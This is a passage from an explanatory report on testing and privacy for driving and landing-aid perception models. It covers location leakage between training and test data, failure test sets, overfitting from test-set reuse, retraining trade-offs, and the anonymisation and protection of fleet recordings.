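| Data set | Original division | Separate places in the same cities | Separate cities or districts |
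|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

Some of the fall could come from harder streets in the new test sets, but there were also direct signs of memorising. One model drew a side road that was not visible in any of its camera images. When Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many images from the nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points with the original division of training and test data, but by at most 0.7 points when the two sets came from separate places.

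The ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so the old scores were still of some use for choosing between models. They were less reliable for design decisions. Training the model to estimate depth as well had appeared to add about three points on nuScenes, but it brought no significant gain once the training and test places were separate.

*Polymap* (2025) notes that most mapping methods still used the original nuScenes division. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which adds aerial photographs to the camera images, reports an overall score of 84.4 on that division. Of the 6,019 validation samples, 5,295 came from areas covered in training, and the model scored 87.2 on these. It scored 54.0 on the 283 samples from clearly outside those areas.

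By late 2026, *MapLightning* (2026) used the division by Lilja and colleagues by default and scored 35.3 on nuScenes. *ReSMap* (2026) reported results on both an overlapping and a separated division. Its score of 84.9 on the overlapping division is weak evidence of how well it would do on new streets.

A newer data set from three German cities separates its scenes by location. Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, kept test scenes more than 50 metres from all others, and training scenes more than 40 metres from validation scenes. They also withheld the maps of the test areas and put 55 scenes that overlapped the training and validation areas into a separate group. However, separating scenes by location can leave other conditions unevenly distributed. Their validation set contains more summer recordings than the other sets, so its roads are drier.

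Both *Polymap* and *MapLightning* consider shared streets less of a problem for detecting moving objects, because different cars and pedestrians are there each time. That is reasonable for most traffic, but a horse-drawn cart that leaves the same farm every morning could still appear in both the training and test sets.

### Dividing the data before anyone looks

The landing aid's manufacturer could randomly divide its 300 airfields before collecting any images, perhaps reserving 60 for testing and leaving 240 for training. Every later recording would then go into the same set as its airfield, and nobody would move an airfield to the other set because its images turned out to be interesting.

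For road data, the company can divide the map into training and test areas with a gap between them. The gaps of 40 to 50 metres in the German data set suit models that map a rectangle of 60 by 30 metres. A detector that reads signs 200 metres away needs a wider gap, or the same sign will appear in both the training and test sets.

Which data to reserve for testing depends on where the system will work. A landing aid sold to any aircraft owner will be used at new airfields, so its tests need airfields that are not in the training data. A robotaxi that stays on the same streets can fairly be tested on those streets, provided the test drives took place after the training drives. Keeping all the data from some vehicles out of training helps to show whether a model depends on the marks and colours of particular cameras. A company that expands into new cities needs separate scores for familiar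 and unfamiliar streets.

With this draw, the resurfaced runway has an 80% chance of belonging to the training group. If it does, engineers can train on all five clips, but they need a different two-tone runway, at a reserved airfield, to test the fix. If no reserved airfield has one, they can darken the first few hundred metres of the runway in images from those airfields. This is weaker evidence, because an artificial seam may be easier to recognise than a real one.

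If the airfield belongs to the test group, the engineers can instead darken parts of runways in the training images, retrain, and test on the five real clips. This tests whether training on artificial seams works on a real one, but not whether the engineers would have anticipated the problem, since they learned from the test data that two-tone runways exist.

The manufacturer may decide that a dangerous failure justifies training on images from an airfield reserved for testing. It should then record the decision and remove all of that airfield's images from the test group. Engineers can test on the airfield again only with a model trained from scratch without those images, so the supply of unseen places is limited.

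### A representative set and a failure set

A company needs one test set that resembles ordinary operation and another that contains past failures:

| | Representative set | Failure set |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Random recordings from reserved places | Clips of known failures, kept out of training |
| What it can show | How often the model fails in service | Whether known failures are fixed and stay fixed |
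| What it cannot show | Performance in conditions too rare to appear in it | How common any failure is, or what is still undiscovered |
| How to update it | Replace old clips with a new random sample | Add new failures and keep the old ones |

Mixing the random sample with the known failures would spoil both tests. A month's random sample of 10,800 clips has only about a 10% chance of containing a condition that occurs in one clip in 100,000. Adding 300 known failures would cover more rare conditions, but the error rate on the combined set would no longer describe ordinary driving.

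A failure set also makes new models look better than they are. If two models each fail on 5% of clips, independently of each other, the new one will pass 95% of the clips the old one failed, even though it is no better. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers and found that a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, against 62% if their errors had been independent. With an average error rate of 24.4%, this implies that a second model of equal accuracy would still get about 30% of the first one's failures right. The company therefore has to check, on the representative set, how many clips the new model gets wrong that the old one got right.

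The training and test sets both need version numbers. Suppose a model passes 180 of 200 tests built from past failures. If engineers add 100 new tests and the model passes 60 of them, its score drops from 90% to 80% even though the model hasn't changed. To compare two models, engineers have to run them on the same version of the test set, and they need a record of which clips each model was trained on.

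### The best of 100 equal models

A test set can lose its value even if none of its clips enter the training data. Suppose engineers compare 100 models on 2,000 clips. Each has a true error rate of 5%, and their test errors are independent. The typical random variation in a model's measured error rate is:

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 2,000) = 0.49 percentage points

The lowest of 100 such results lies, on average, about 2.5 times this far below the true rate:

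5% − 2.5 × 0.49% ≈ 3.8%

On 2,000 new clips, the winning model would probably make about 100 errors (5%), like all the others, even though it seems to have eliminated a quarter of the errors. Comparing 1,000 models would lower the winner's apparent error rate to about 3.4%, while testing the original 100 on 20,000 clips would raise it to about 4.6%.

The bias can grow much faster when engineers use each score to design the next model. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with an attack on a competition with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that get more than half the answers right, and takes a majority vote on each question. The vote combines the small advantages of these lists, so the final list scores well on the questions used for the published scores but no better than a coin toss on any others.

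### Releasing less of the score

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Suppose the margin is half a percentage point and the best error rate so far is 5.0%. A model with an error rate of 4.8% is still reported as 5.0%, and one with 4.3% is reported as 4.5%, because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest half point. This keeps engineers from learning anything from small changes, which are often luck.

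With k models and n test clips, the attack can produce an error on the order of √(k/n). The Ladder limits the error to about the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 100 models to 100,000 multiplies the attack's error by about 32 and the Ladder's limit by about 1.4. Blum and Hardt scored 1,785 entries from a real photo competition with a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, and the ranking hardly changed.

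*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. An engineer submits a measurement, such as a model's error rate, and the software compares its values on the training data and the hidden data. If the two are close, the engineer receives only a confirmation. If not, the software returns a figure with random noise added. The number of measurements it can safely check grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the engineer does not overfit too often.

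Neither method makes the score of the best of 100 models trustworthy. The Ladder would still report a lucky 3.8% as about 4.0%, and Blum and Hardt prove that no method can entirely avoid such errors, even when the models are fixed in advance. To produce the figure it gives a regulator, the company needs a test set that it has not used to choose the model.

### How large the effect is in practice

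Reusing test sets has caused less overfitting in competitions on the platform Kaggle than early papers expected. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites these competitions as clear evidence of the problem. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues later checked 120 of them in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data and decides the winner on another, so the gap between the two scores gives an estimate of the overfitting. Even among the top entries, the gap was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

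The exceptions are a warning for anyone building a test set from fleet clips. One competition used just 90 examples for the published scores. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from only seven people. A company with 2,000 clips from seven drives could have the same problem.

Leading models lost up to 15% accuracy on the rebuilt image collections, but this is poor evidence of overfitting. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that the models kept almost exactly the same order on the new images, and that gains on the old test carried over. It attributes the losses to slightly harder images.

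The effect is small partly because models share mistakes. If the errors of the 100 models were as correlated as those of the classifiers that Mania and colleagues compared, the best model would appear to have an error rate of about 4.2% instead of 3.8%.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect by training 36,000 models. For each design, they tried 30 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and chose the best on either a validation set or the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points, with the largest effect on the smallest dataset. The top design was the same either way, but 18 of 40 designs overtook a rival when only that design was tuned on the test set. A company that tunes its new model on the test set and compares it with an older model tuned on other data could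 wrongly conclude that the new one is better.

These settings were random, whereas automated agents that keep improving a model use the results of earlier trials to choose what to try next. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tested several rules for accepting an agent's updates. When the rule was to take the best result on a reused set of 2,000 examples, nearly 20% of the accepted updates brought no real improvement. The total gain was still large, so the main danger is trusting each individual update.

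Vehicle developers also look at many scores, such as errors at night, in rain and near pedestrians. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this weakens the Ladder's protection, because a model that isn't the best overall can still set a record on some combination of scores. In deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, feedback on separate tasks led to the attacker's model coming first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 95% of trials. With feedback on only the total, this happened in 49% of trials. They leave open how often it happens in ordinary development. A company could show its engineers detailed results on the validation set and only a few overall figures from the test set.

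### What retraining gains and what it can cost

Adding rare cases to the training data can make a model worse at ordinary ones. A car trained on thousands of examples of ground-off lane markings might start to ignore real markings that are only worn.

Suppose retraining cuts the landing aid's failure rate on two-tone runways from 50% to 5%, but raises it on ordinary runways from 0.10% to 0.11%. If one image in 10,000 shows a two-tone runway, the overall error rate rises from 0.105% to 0.110%. If one in 50 does, the overall rate falls from 1.1% to 0.2%. The overall rate stays the same if about one image in 4,500 shows a two-tone runway. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but a manufacturer might accept several small errors to avoid one of 300 metres.

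Such a loss is hard to detect. The old model would make about 100 errors on 100,000 random images of ordinary runways, and the new one 110. If they had 80 errors in common, the new model would have fixed 20 errors and introduced 30 others. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about seven between two such counts, so the manufacturer couldn't be confident that the new model was worse.

Experiments support adding rare cases to ordinary data, but not replacing ordinary data with them. Zhu and Yoon got worse models when they trained on too small a selection, and so did Reis and colleagues. In a simulation by Hindy and colleagues, retraining on recent images greatly reduced the error at a new airport, but that result does not show how the retrained model would perform at the old one. A company needs to measure performance in both new and old conditions, using clips from places the model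 has not seen.

### Why the landing aid doesn't learn in flight

A model could in principle adjust itself after every landing, but EASA's 2025 proposal leaves out systems that keep learning during operation. EASA's development process for learned systems, described as W-shaped in a report with Daedalean (EASA, 2021), helps to explain why. Developers manage the data, train the model and verify the training, then put the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again there. An independent check also covers the data and the learning. All this evidence is about one fixed model, so it would be out of date if the model changed itself in flight.

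The landing aid would also have nobody on board to label its images. It could learn from satellite positioning and a runway database, but if the database were out of date, it would learn the wrong position. With 200 aircraft learning separately, the manufacturer would soon have 200 different models to investigate. The models would also learn from landings at the reserved airfields, which would spoil those airfields for testing.

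Field data therefore reach the aircraft through a new version of the model that the manufacturer has trained, tested and had assessed. If this process takes three months, the fleet will make about 18,000 more approaches with the old model, including 60 to the resurfaced runway. The manufacturer can at least warn pilots about that airfield on the day it confirms the fault.

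## How can people's privacy be protected in the recordings?

When engineers keep a clip as a permanent test, they also keep a record of the people in it, most of whom don't know that a car filmed them. The car's owner may have agreed to share data, but the pedestrians, the passengers and the family whose garden faces the road have not. Blurring faces and number plates removes the most obvious clues, but people can still be identified by how they look and move, or by where and when they travel.

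### What gives people away

Outward-facing cameras record faces, license plates, house fronts and sometimes the inside of a garage. Cabin cameras and microphones also record the faces and voices of the people in the car. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) point out in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* that hiding a face is often not enough, because gait, clothing, ears and body shape can also identify someone.

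Whether a face is recognisable depends on its size in the image:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width ÷ distance

In images from a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a face 16 centimetres wide spans 27 pixels at 10 metres and 8 pixels at 33 metres. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (Buettner, Azer and Flohr, 2026) cites research in which people did no better than guessing once the eyes of an unfamiliar face were 10 pixels apart, which for this camera happens at about 10 metres. Friends and face-recognition software may do better. The landing aid's image is only 512 pixels wide, so with the same view a face would span just 8 pixels at 9 metres, and the aid would almost never record a recognisable one. Its log still shows which aircraft landed where and when, which may be enough to identify the pilot.

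Location data can single people out even without images. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues analysed 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, with positions accurate only to the nearest phone mast and hour. In 95% of cases, four points chosen at random from one person's trace matched nobody else's. Making the positions ten times coarser would reduce this uniqueness by only about a fifth.

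The example car sends three clips a month, each with a place and a time. If the company files them under a permanent car number, after two months it has six places and times for the same car. Someone with other location data, such as phone records, might then be able to work out who was driving, even if the company had blurred every face.

### What has gone wrong

In 2023, nine former Tesla employees told Reuters that staff had privately shared sensitive images from customers' cars between 2019 and 2022. One described being able to see inside people's garages, and one video apparently showed a naked man walking up to a car (Fortune, 2023). Staff also shared recordings of crashes and road-rage incidents over an internal messaging system, according to The National's *Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars* (2023). A hard-braking trigger selects recordings of incidents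 like these.

Reuters did not see the shared images and could not establish how many people were involved. F&I and Showroom reports that some former employees said the only sharing they had seen was for work. Encrypting the files would not have prevented the sharing, because the hundreds of people Tesla employed to label images had to see them. US senators Markey and Blumenthal asked Tesla why its policies and technical measures had failed.

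Volkswagen's software subsidiary Cariad left movement data from around 800,000 electric cars poorly protected in Amazon's cloud, according to heise online's *Stored in the cloud*. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, alerted Cariad in November 2024. The leak involved no cameras, but Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks* reports that the data gave precise locations for 460,000 of the cars, including more than 30 Hamburg police cars.

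In the opinion piece *Comment on the VW data breach*, Steevens reports that the club's researchers used the locations to reconstruct daily routines, visits to brothels and the identities of intelligence staff. The coordinates had six decimal places, a resolution of about 10 centimetres. Ordinary satellite positioning is only accurate to within a few metres, but that is enough to pick out a house. Steevens argues that a company needs charge levels and distances to improve its batteries, not coordinates and exact times.

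Steevens also called for a fine of up to €12.8 billion. The data protection regulator in Lower Saxony, Volkswagen's home state, imposed a total of about €705,000 in fines on companies and individuals in 2025, according to LfD Niedersachsen's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*.

American authorities have taken stronger action against General Motors (GM) for selling data. On 29 October 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle claims by 36 states that it had sold drivers' location and behaviour data to brokers, who passed it on to insurers. GM must now get drivers' express consent before collecting or sharing such data (Smalley, 2026, *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*). The case concerned nearly 10.3 million drivers (Law360, *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*). A separate settlement with California cost GM $12.75 million (Walford, 2026, *GM Agrees to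 $232.75 Million in Settlements Over Selling Connected Car Data*). An order by the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, also bars GM from giving certain data to consumer reporting agencies.

The GM case matters for safety recording because insurers can raise premiums using the same hard-braking records that can help engineers find hazards. Drivers who fear higher premiums have a good reason to refuse safety recording.

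### What the law requires of outward-facing cameras

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to recordings that can identify people. In 2019, Austrian police stopped a Volkswagen test car near Salzburg because of unusual attachments, which turned out to be cameras. The Lower Saxony regulator later fined the company €1.1 million, as it announced in LfD Niedersachsen's *1,1 Millionen Euro Bußgeld gegen Volkswagen* (2022). It found four failings:

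- The car had no signs telling other road users who was filming them, why, and how long the company would keep the data.
- Volkswagen had no data-processing contract with the firm that carried out the drives.
- It had not assessed the risks to people's privacy beforehand.
- Its records did not explain its protective measures.

The regulator did not object to the recording itself, partly because its purpose was to prevent accidents. The GDPR therefore leaves room for safety recording, but the case concerned a test car, and magnetic signs would hardly be practical on a million customers' cars. The European Data Protection Board's 2021 guidelines on connected vehicles leave the filming of public places to national law. LfD Niedersachsen has also fined private individuals for using dashcams on public roads. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in its digital omnibus package,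 which was still under negotiation when the regulator wrote its report for 2025.

Under China's trial provisions on vehicle data security, in force since October 2021, a company that films people outside a car for safety reasons and cannot get their consent must anonymise the images before they leave the car. It can delete images that identify someone or mask the faces in them. Video taken outside the car that shows faces or licence plates counts as "important data", which companies must store in China.

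### Filtering, trimming, locking and deleting

| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| On-board filtering, such as switching off cameras in the owner's garage | Leaks of data that the car never saved | Engineers cannot recover an event that the filter discarded |
| Cutting off the start and end of each trip | A trace that leads to the owner's door | No recordings from driveways and home streets |
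| Encryption | Thieves reading files they have copied | The company must guard the keys and can lose them |
| Limited, logged access | Staff browsing clips they don't need | Slower labelling and investigation |
| Deletion after a fixed period | Leaks of old data | Nobody can search old recordings for a newly discovered condition |

Trimming trips to hide the owner's home address can reveal it if done carelessly. If the software removes everything within 500 metres of the home, the shortened trips all end on a circle around it, and three points on a circle are enough to calculate its centre. The software can avoid this by moving the centre a random distance once and using that same centre for every trip. If it chose a new centre for each trip, an attacker could average them to estimate where the home is.

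How well encryption protects recordings depends on where the company keeps its keys. According to Steevens, the Chaos Computer Club found login details for Cariad's cloud storage in a freely accessible file. If the decryption keys had been in the same file, encryption would not have protected the data.

Deleting recordings conflicts most directly with the search for novel conditions, but a company can quickly delete most footage and keep only confirmed failures and a random sample. It can also have a separate team hold the list that links clips to cars. Airlines do something similar with a gatekeeper, the only person who knows which crew flew a flight.

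### Blurring and synthetic faces

Buettner and colleagues built a tool that finds people and vehicles in an image, then enlarges each vehicle to look for license plates and occupants. It estimates the position of each person's head in three dimensions and blurs the head unless it faces away. It fills plates with white so that nobody can recover the characters by combining several blurred images.

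They tested it and several existing tools on 300 images containing 349 faces and 610 licence plates, recorded from a car and a small vehicle on a cycle lane. A face or plate counts as protected if the tool covers at least 80% of the box around it.

| Tool | Faces protected | Plates protected | Areas covered by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buettner and colleagues' tool | 97.1% | 93.4% | 212 |
| deface | 96.6% | Does not cover plates | 414 |
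| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7% | 73.0% | 536 |
| EgoBlur, default setting | 42.7% | 40.7% | 8 |

The new tool had an advantage in the comparison, because its makers tuned it on recordings from the same vehicles. But it also did best on a separate public data set, where it protected 97.8% of faces and 95.5% of licence plates.

Even at these rates, the tool leaves some faces uncovered in video. If it misses 2.9% of faces in each image, independently of the other images, a face in view for two seconds at 30 images a second has an 83% chance of appearing uncovered at least once. Real misses tend to come in runs, so the true chance is lower, but one clear image is enough to identify someone. Tracking each face from image to image could help the tool cover the faces it misses, and Buettner and colleagues plan to add tracking.

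The tool can also replace a blurred head with a synthetic face that looks in the same direction. This helps engineers because the direction of a pedestrian's head shows whether they have seen the car. On images with synthetic faces, software that locates body joints scored 79.6 out of 100 for agreement with its results on the original images, compared with 54.1 on images with blurred faces.

To test privacy, the researchers used face-recognition software to try to match 225 altered faces to the originals. It matched 4.0% of the blurred faces and 6.2% of those with synthetic replacements. It still matched about half of the lightly blurred faces and 65% of those replaced using an earlier method, LDFA, so a synthetic face does not guarantee privacy. In a harder test against images taken slightly later, the software matched only 18.6% of the unaltered faces, so a low score in that test is weak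 evidence of protection against a better attacker.

The tool is also slow. It takes about three seconds per image on a powerful graphics card, so a 20-second clip from eight cameras would take four hours, or more than nine with synthetic faces. A company using it would have to upload the clip first and blur it in the data centre, which the Chinese rules would not allow without consent. Blurring the clip in the car would require a faster detector, which may miss more of what should be blurred.

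### Do anonymised images train worse detectors?

Hukkelås and Lindseth trained models on altered images from two driving data sets and tested them on the originals. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how well the models found and outlined people.

| Training images | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| Blurred faces | 34.9 | 31.7 |
| Synthetic faces | 35.0 | 31.6 |
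| Blurred bodies | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Synthetic bodies | 20.3 | 12.8 |

Blurring faces made almost no difference to the models' ability to find people, but blurring whole bodies nearly destroyed it. Replacing bodies with synthetic ones recovered only part of the loss. Other researchers have found that anonymisation does little harm. In *R-LiViT* (2025), a detector scored 37.65 for people after training on original images and 37.55 after training on anonymised ones. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) reports no statistically significant loss from either blurring or synthetic replacement.

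This is partly because few faces are visible in driving images. The face detector found a face for only 687 of the 9,954 people in the BDD100K training images, so the "blurred faces" version left most people unchanged. On a collection of everyday photographs with larger faces, blurring reduced the score for locating body joints from 65.2 to 53.5, while replacing faces with synthetic ones reduced it to 60.6. A car company could therefore expect altering faces to harm a model that reads pedestrians' head movements or watches the driver more than it harms one that only detects people.

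Anonymised images that work for training may not work for investigating a failure. Blurring changes the input, so the model may not repeat its mistake when an engineer replays the clip. Engineers may need to finish investigating with the original clip before deleting it.

### Sending numbers instead of pictures

A car can send a list of detected objects, which contains no faces, or an embedding, which people can't read by eye. But software can recover some of the information in an embedding. *TrustCLIP* (2026) uses an image generator to rebuild revealing pictures from the embeddings of CLIP, a widely used image network. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) finds that an attacker can infer what a scene contains without rebuilding the picture.

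Faces are harder to recover from a network's embeddings if the network was not built to recognise them. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tried four methods of rebuilding faces from embeddings. With a face-recognition network, 67 to 100% of the rebuilt faces matched the right person, depending on the method. With general-purpose networks such as CLIP, the rate was zero or a few per cent. The researchers work for Persona Identities, a company with a commercial interest in such networks, and they acknowledge that failed attacks do not prove privacy.

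The choice of network also affects whether text can be recovered. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) describes an attack on the embeddings, or lists of numbers, that two language models compute from images of pages. The attacker's best guesses included the correct access code for 21 of 24 pages with one model and for none with the other. Number plates are also short codes, so a company should run this kind of attack on its own embeddings before treating them as anonymous.

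Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Concealing Cooperative Perception for BEV Scene Segmentation*, studied the bird's-eye-view data that cars could share. They used this data to rebuild camera images that showed the type and colour of nearby vehicles, then trained a second network to hide such details. The protection left accuracy almost unchanged, with a scene-mapping score of 57.28 instead of 57.29. But the similarity of the rebuilt images to the originals fell only from 0.352 to 0.347, on a scale where 1 means identical, so the evidence that the protection hides much is weak.

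### Learning without collecting the images

In federated learning, each car trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the model's weights. A server combines them:

new weights = old weights + sum over all cars of (n<sub>k</sub> ÷ n) × change<sub>k</sub>

Here n<sub>k</sub> is the number of examples in car k, n is the total number, and change<sub>k</sub> is the change that car k computed. The images stay in the cars, but the changes can reveal them. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed training images from such changes. Secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server read only the sum of many cars' changes, makes this much harder.

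Federated learning is poorly suited to finding novel conditions because the recordings stay on board, where engineers never see them. If a car mistook a horse-drawn cart for a parked van, nobody would correct the label, and the same would be true of a landing aid that learned in flight. Even if the label were right, the car's update would make up only 0.01% of the average in a fleet of 10,000 cars with equal amounts of data.

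Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result, whatever else they know. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of results S:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11 when ε = 0.1, and at most 2.72 when ε = 1. If each person adds at most one to a count, a company can protect the published count by adding random noise with a typical size of √2 ÷ ε, which is about 14 when ε = 0.1 and 1.4 when ε = 1.

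Noise of that size hardly affects an estimate of 40,000 failures across a fleet. But if 11 drivers each reported the same ground-off lane marking, the stronger setting would hide all 11 reports, and no useful setting would reliably reveal a condition that only one person had met. The company could still publish the number of condition types it has seen exactly once, which the Good-Turing estimate uses. If each person contributes one clip, adding or removing that clip changes this number by at most one. With ε = 1, a true value of 40 would typically be published as a value between about 38 and 42, and publishing it would not reveal what any of the conditions were.

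Engineers can also train a model with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise to the updates. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in 2019 that this reduces accuracy most for groups with few examples, the cases a search for novel conditions is meant to help.

### Unusual people are the hardest to hide

If only one person in a district drives a horse-drawn cart, neighbours would recognise the cart even with the driver's face blurred. Replacing the whole scene with something ordinary would remove the reason for keeping the clip. The same problem arises with someone who has an unusual wheelchair or a distinctive walk.

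Anonymisation tools are also likely to fail on such scenes, because their makers have to anticipate where identifying details appear. Buettner and colleagues' tool looks for plates on 17 kinds of vehicle and attachment, including trams, cargo bikes and tractors, but not on horse-drawn carts. In Germany, many such carts must show the owner's name and home town on the side, which a tool that looks only for faces and plates would leave readable. The researchers note that company names and phone numbers on vans can also identify people. Their tool can search for text, but only if someone thinks to add the instruction.

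The tool's mistakes can also harm the investigation. On the public data set, it covered 7,333 areas that contained no plate, almost as many as the 7,436 real plates it protected. It could put a white patch over an unfamiliar object that looks like a plate before any engineer sees the object.

A company can reduce the risk by giving each employee only the part of the record they need. Labellers can work on the cart's images without knowing the place or date, while a few investigators keep the location in case other cars record the same cart. Engineers could then recreate the scene in a simulator with an invented driver, check that the model makes the same mistake, and delete the original recording. The images of the ground-off lane marking are easier to make private, because once engineers have found the cause, they can crop them to the road surface, which removes every person, plate and house.
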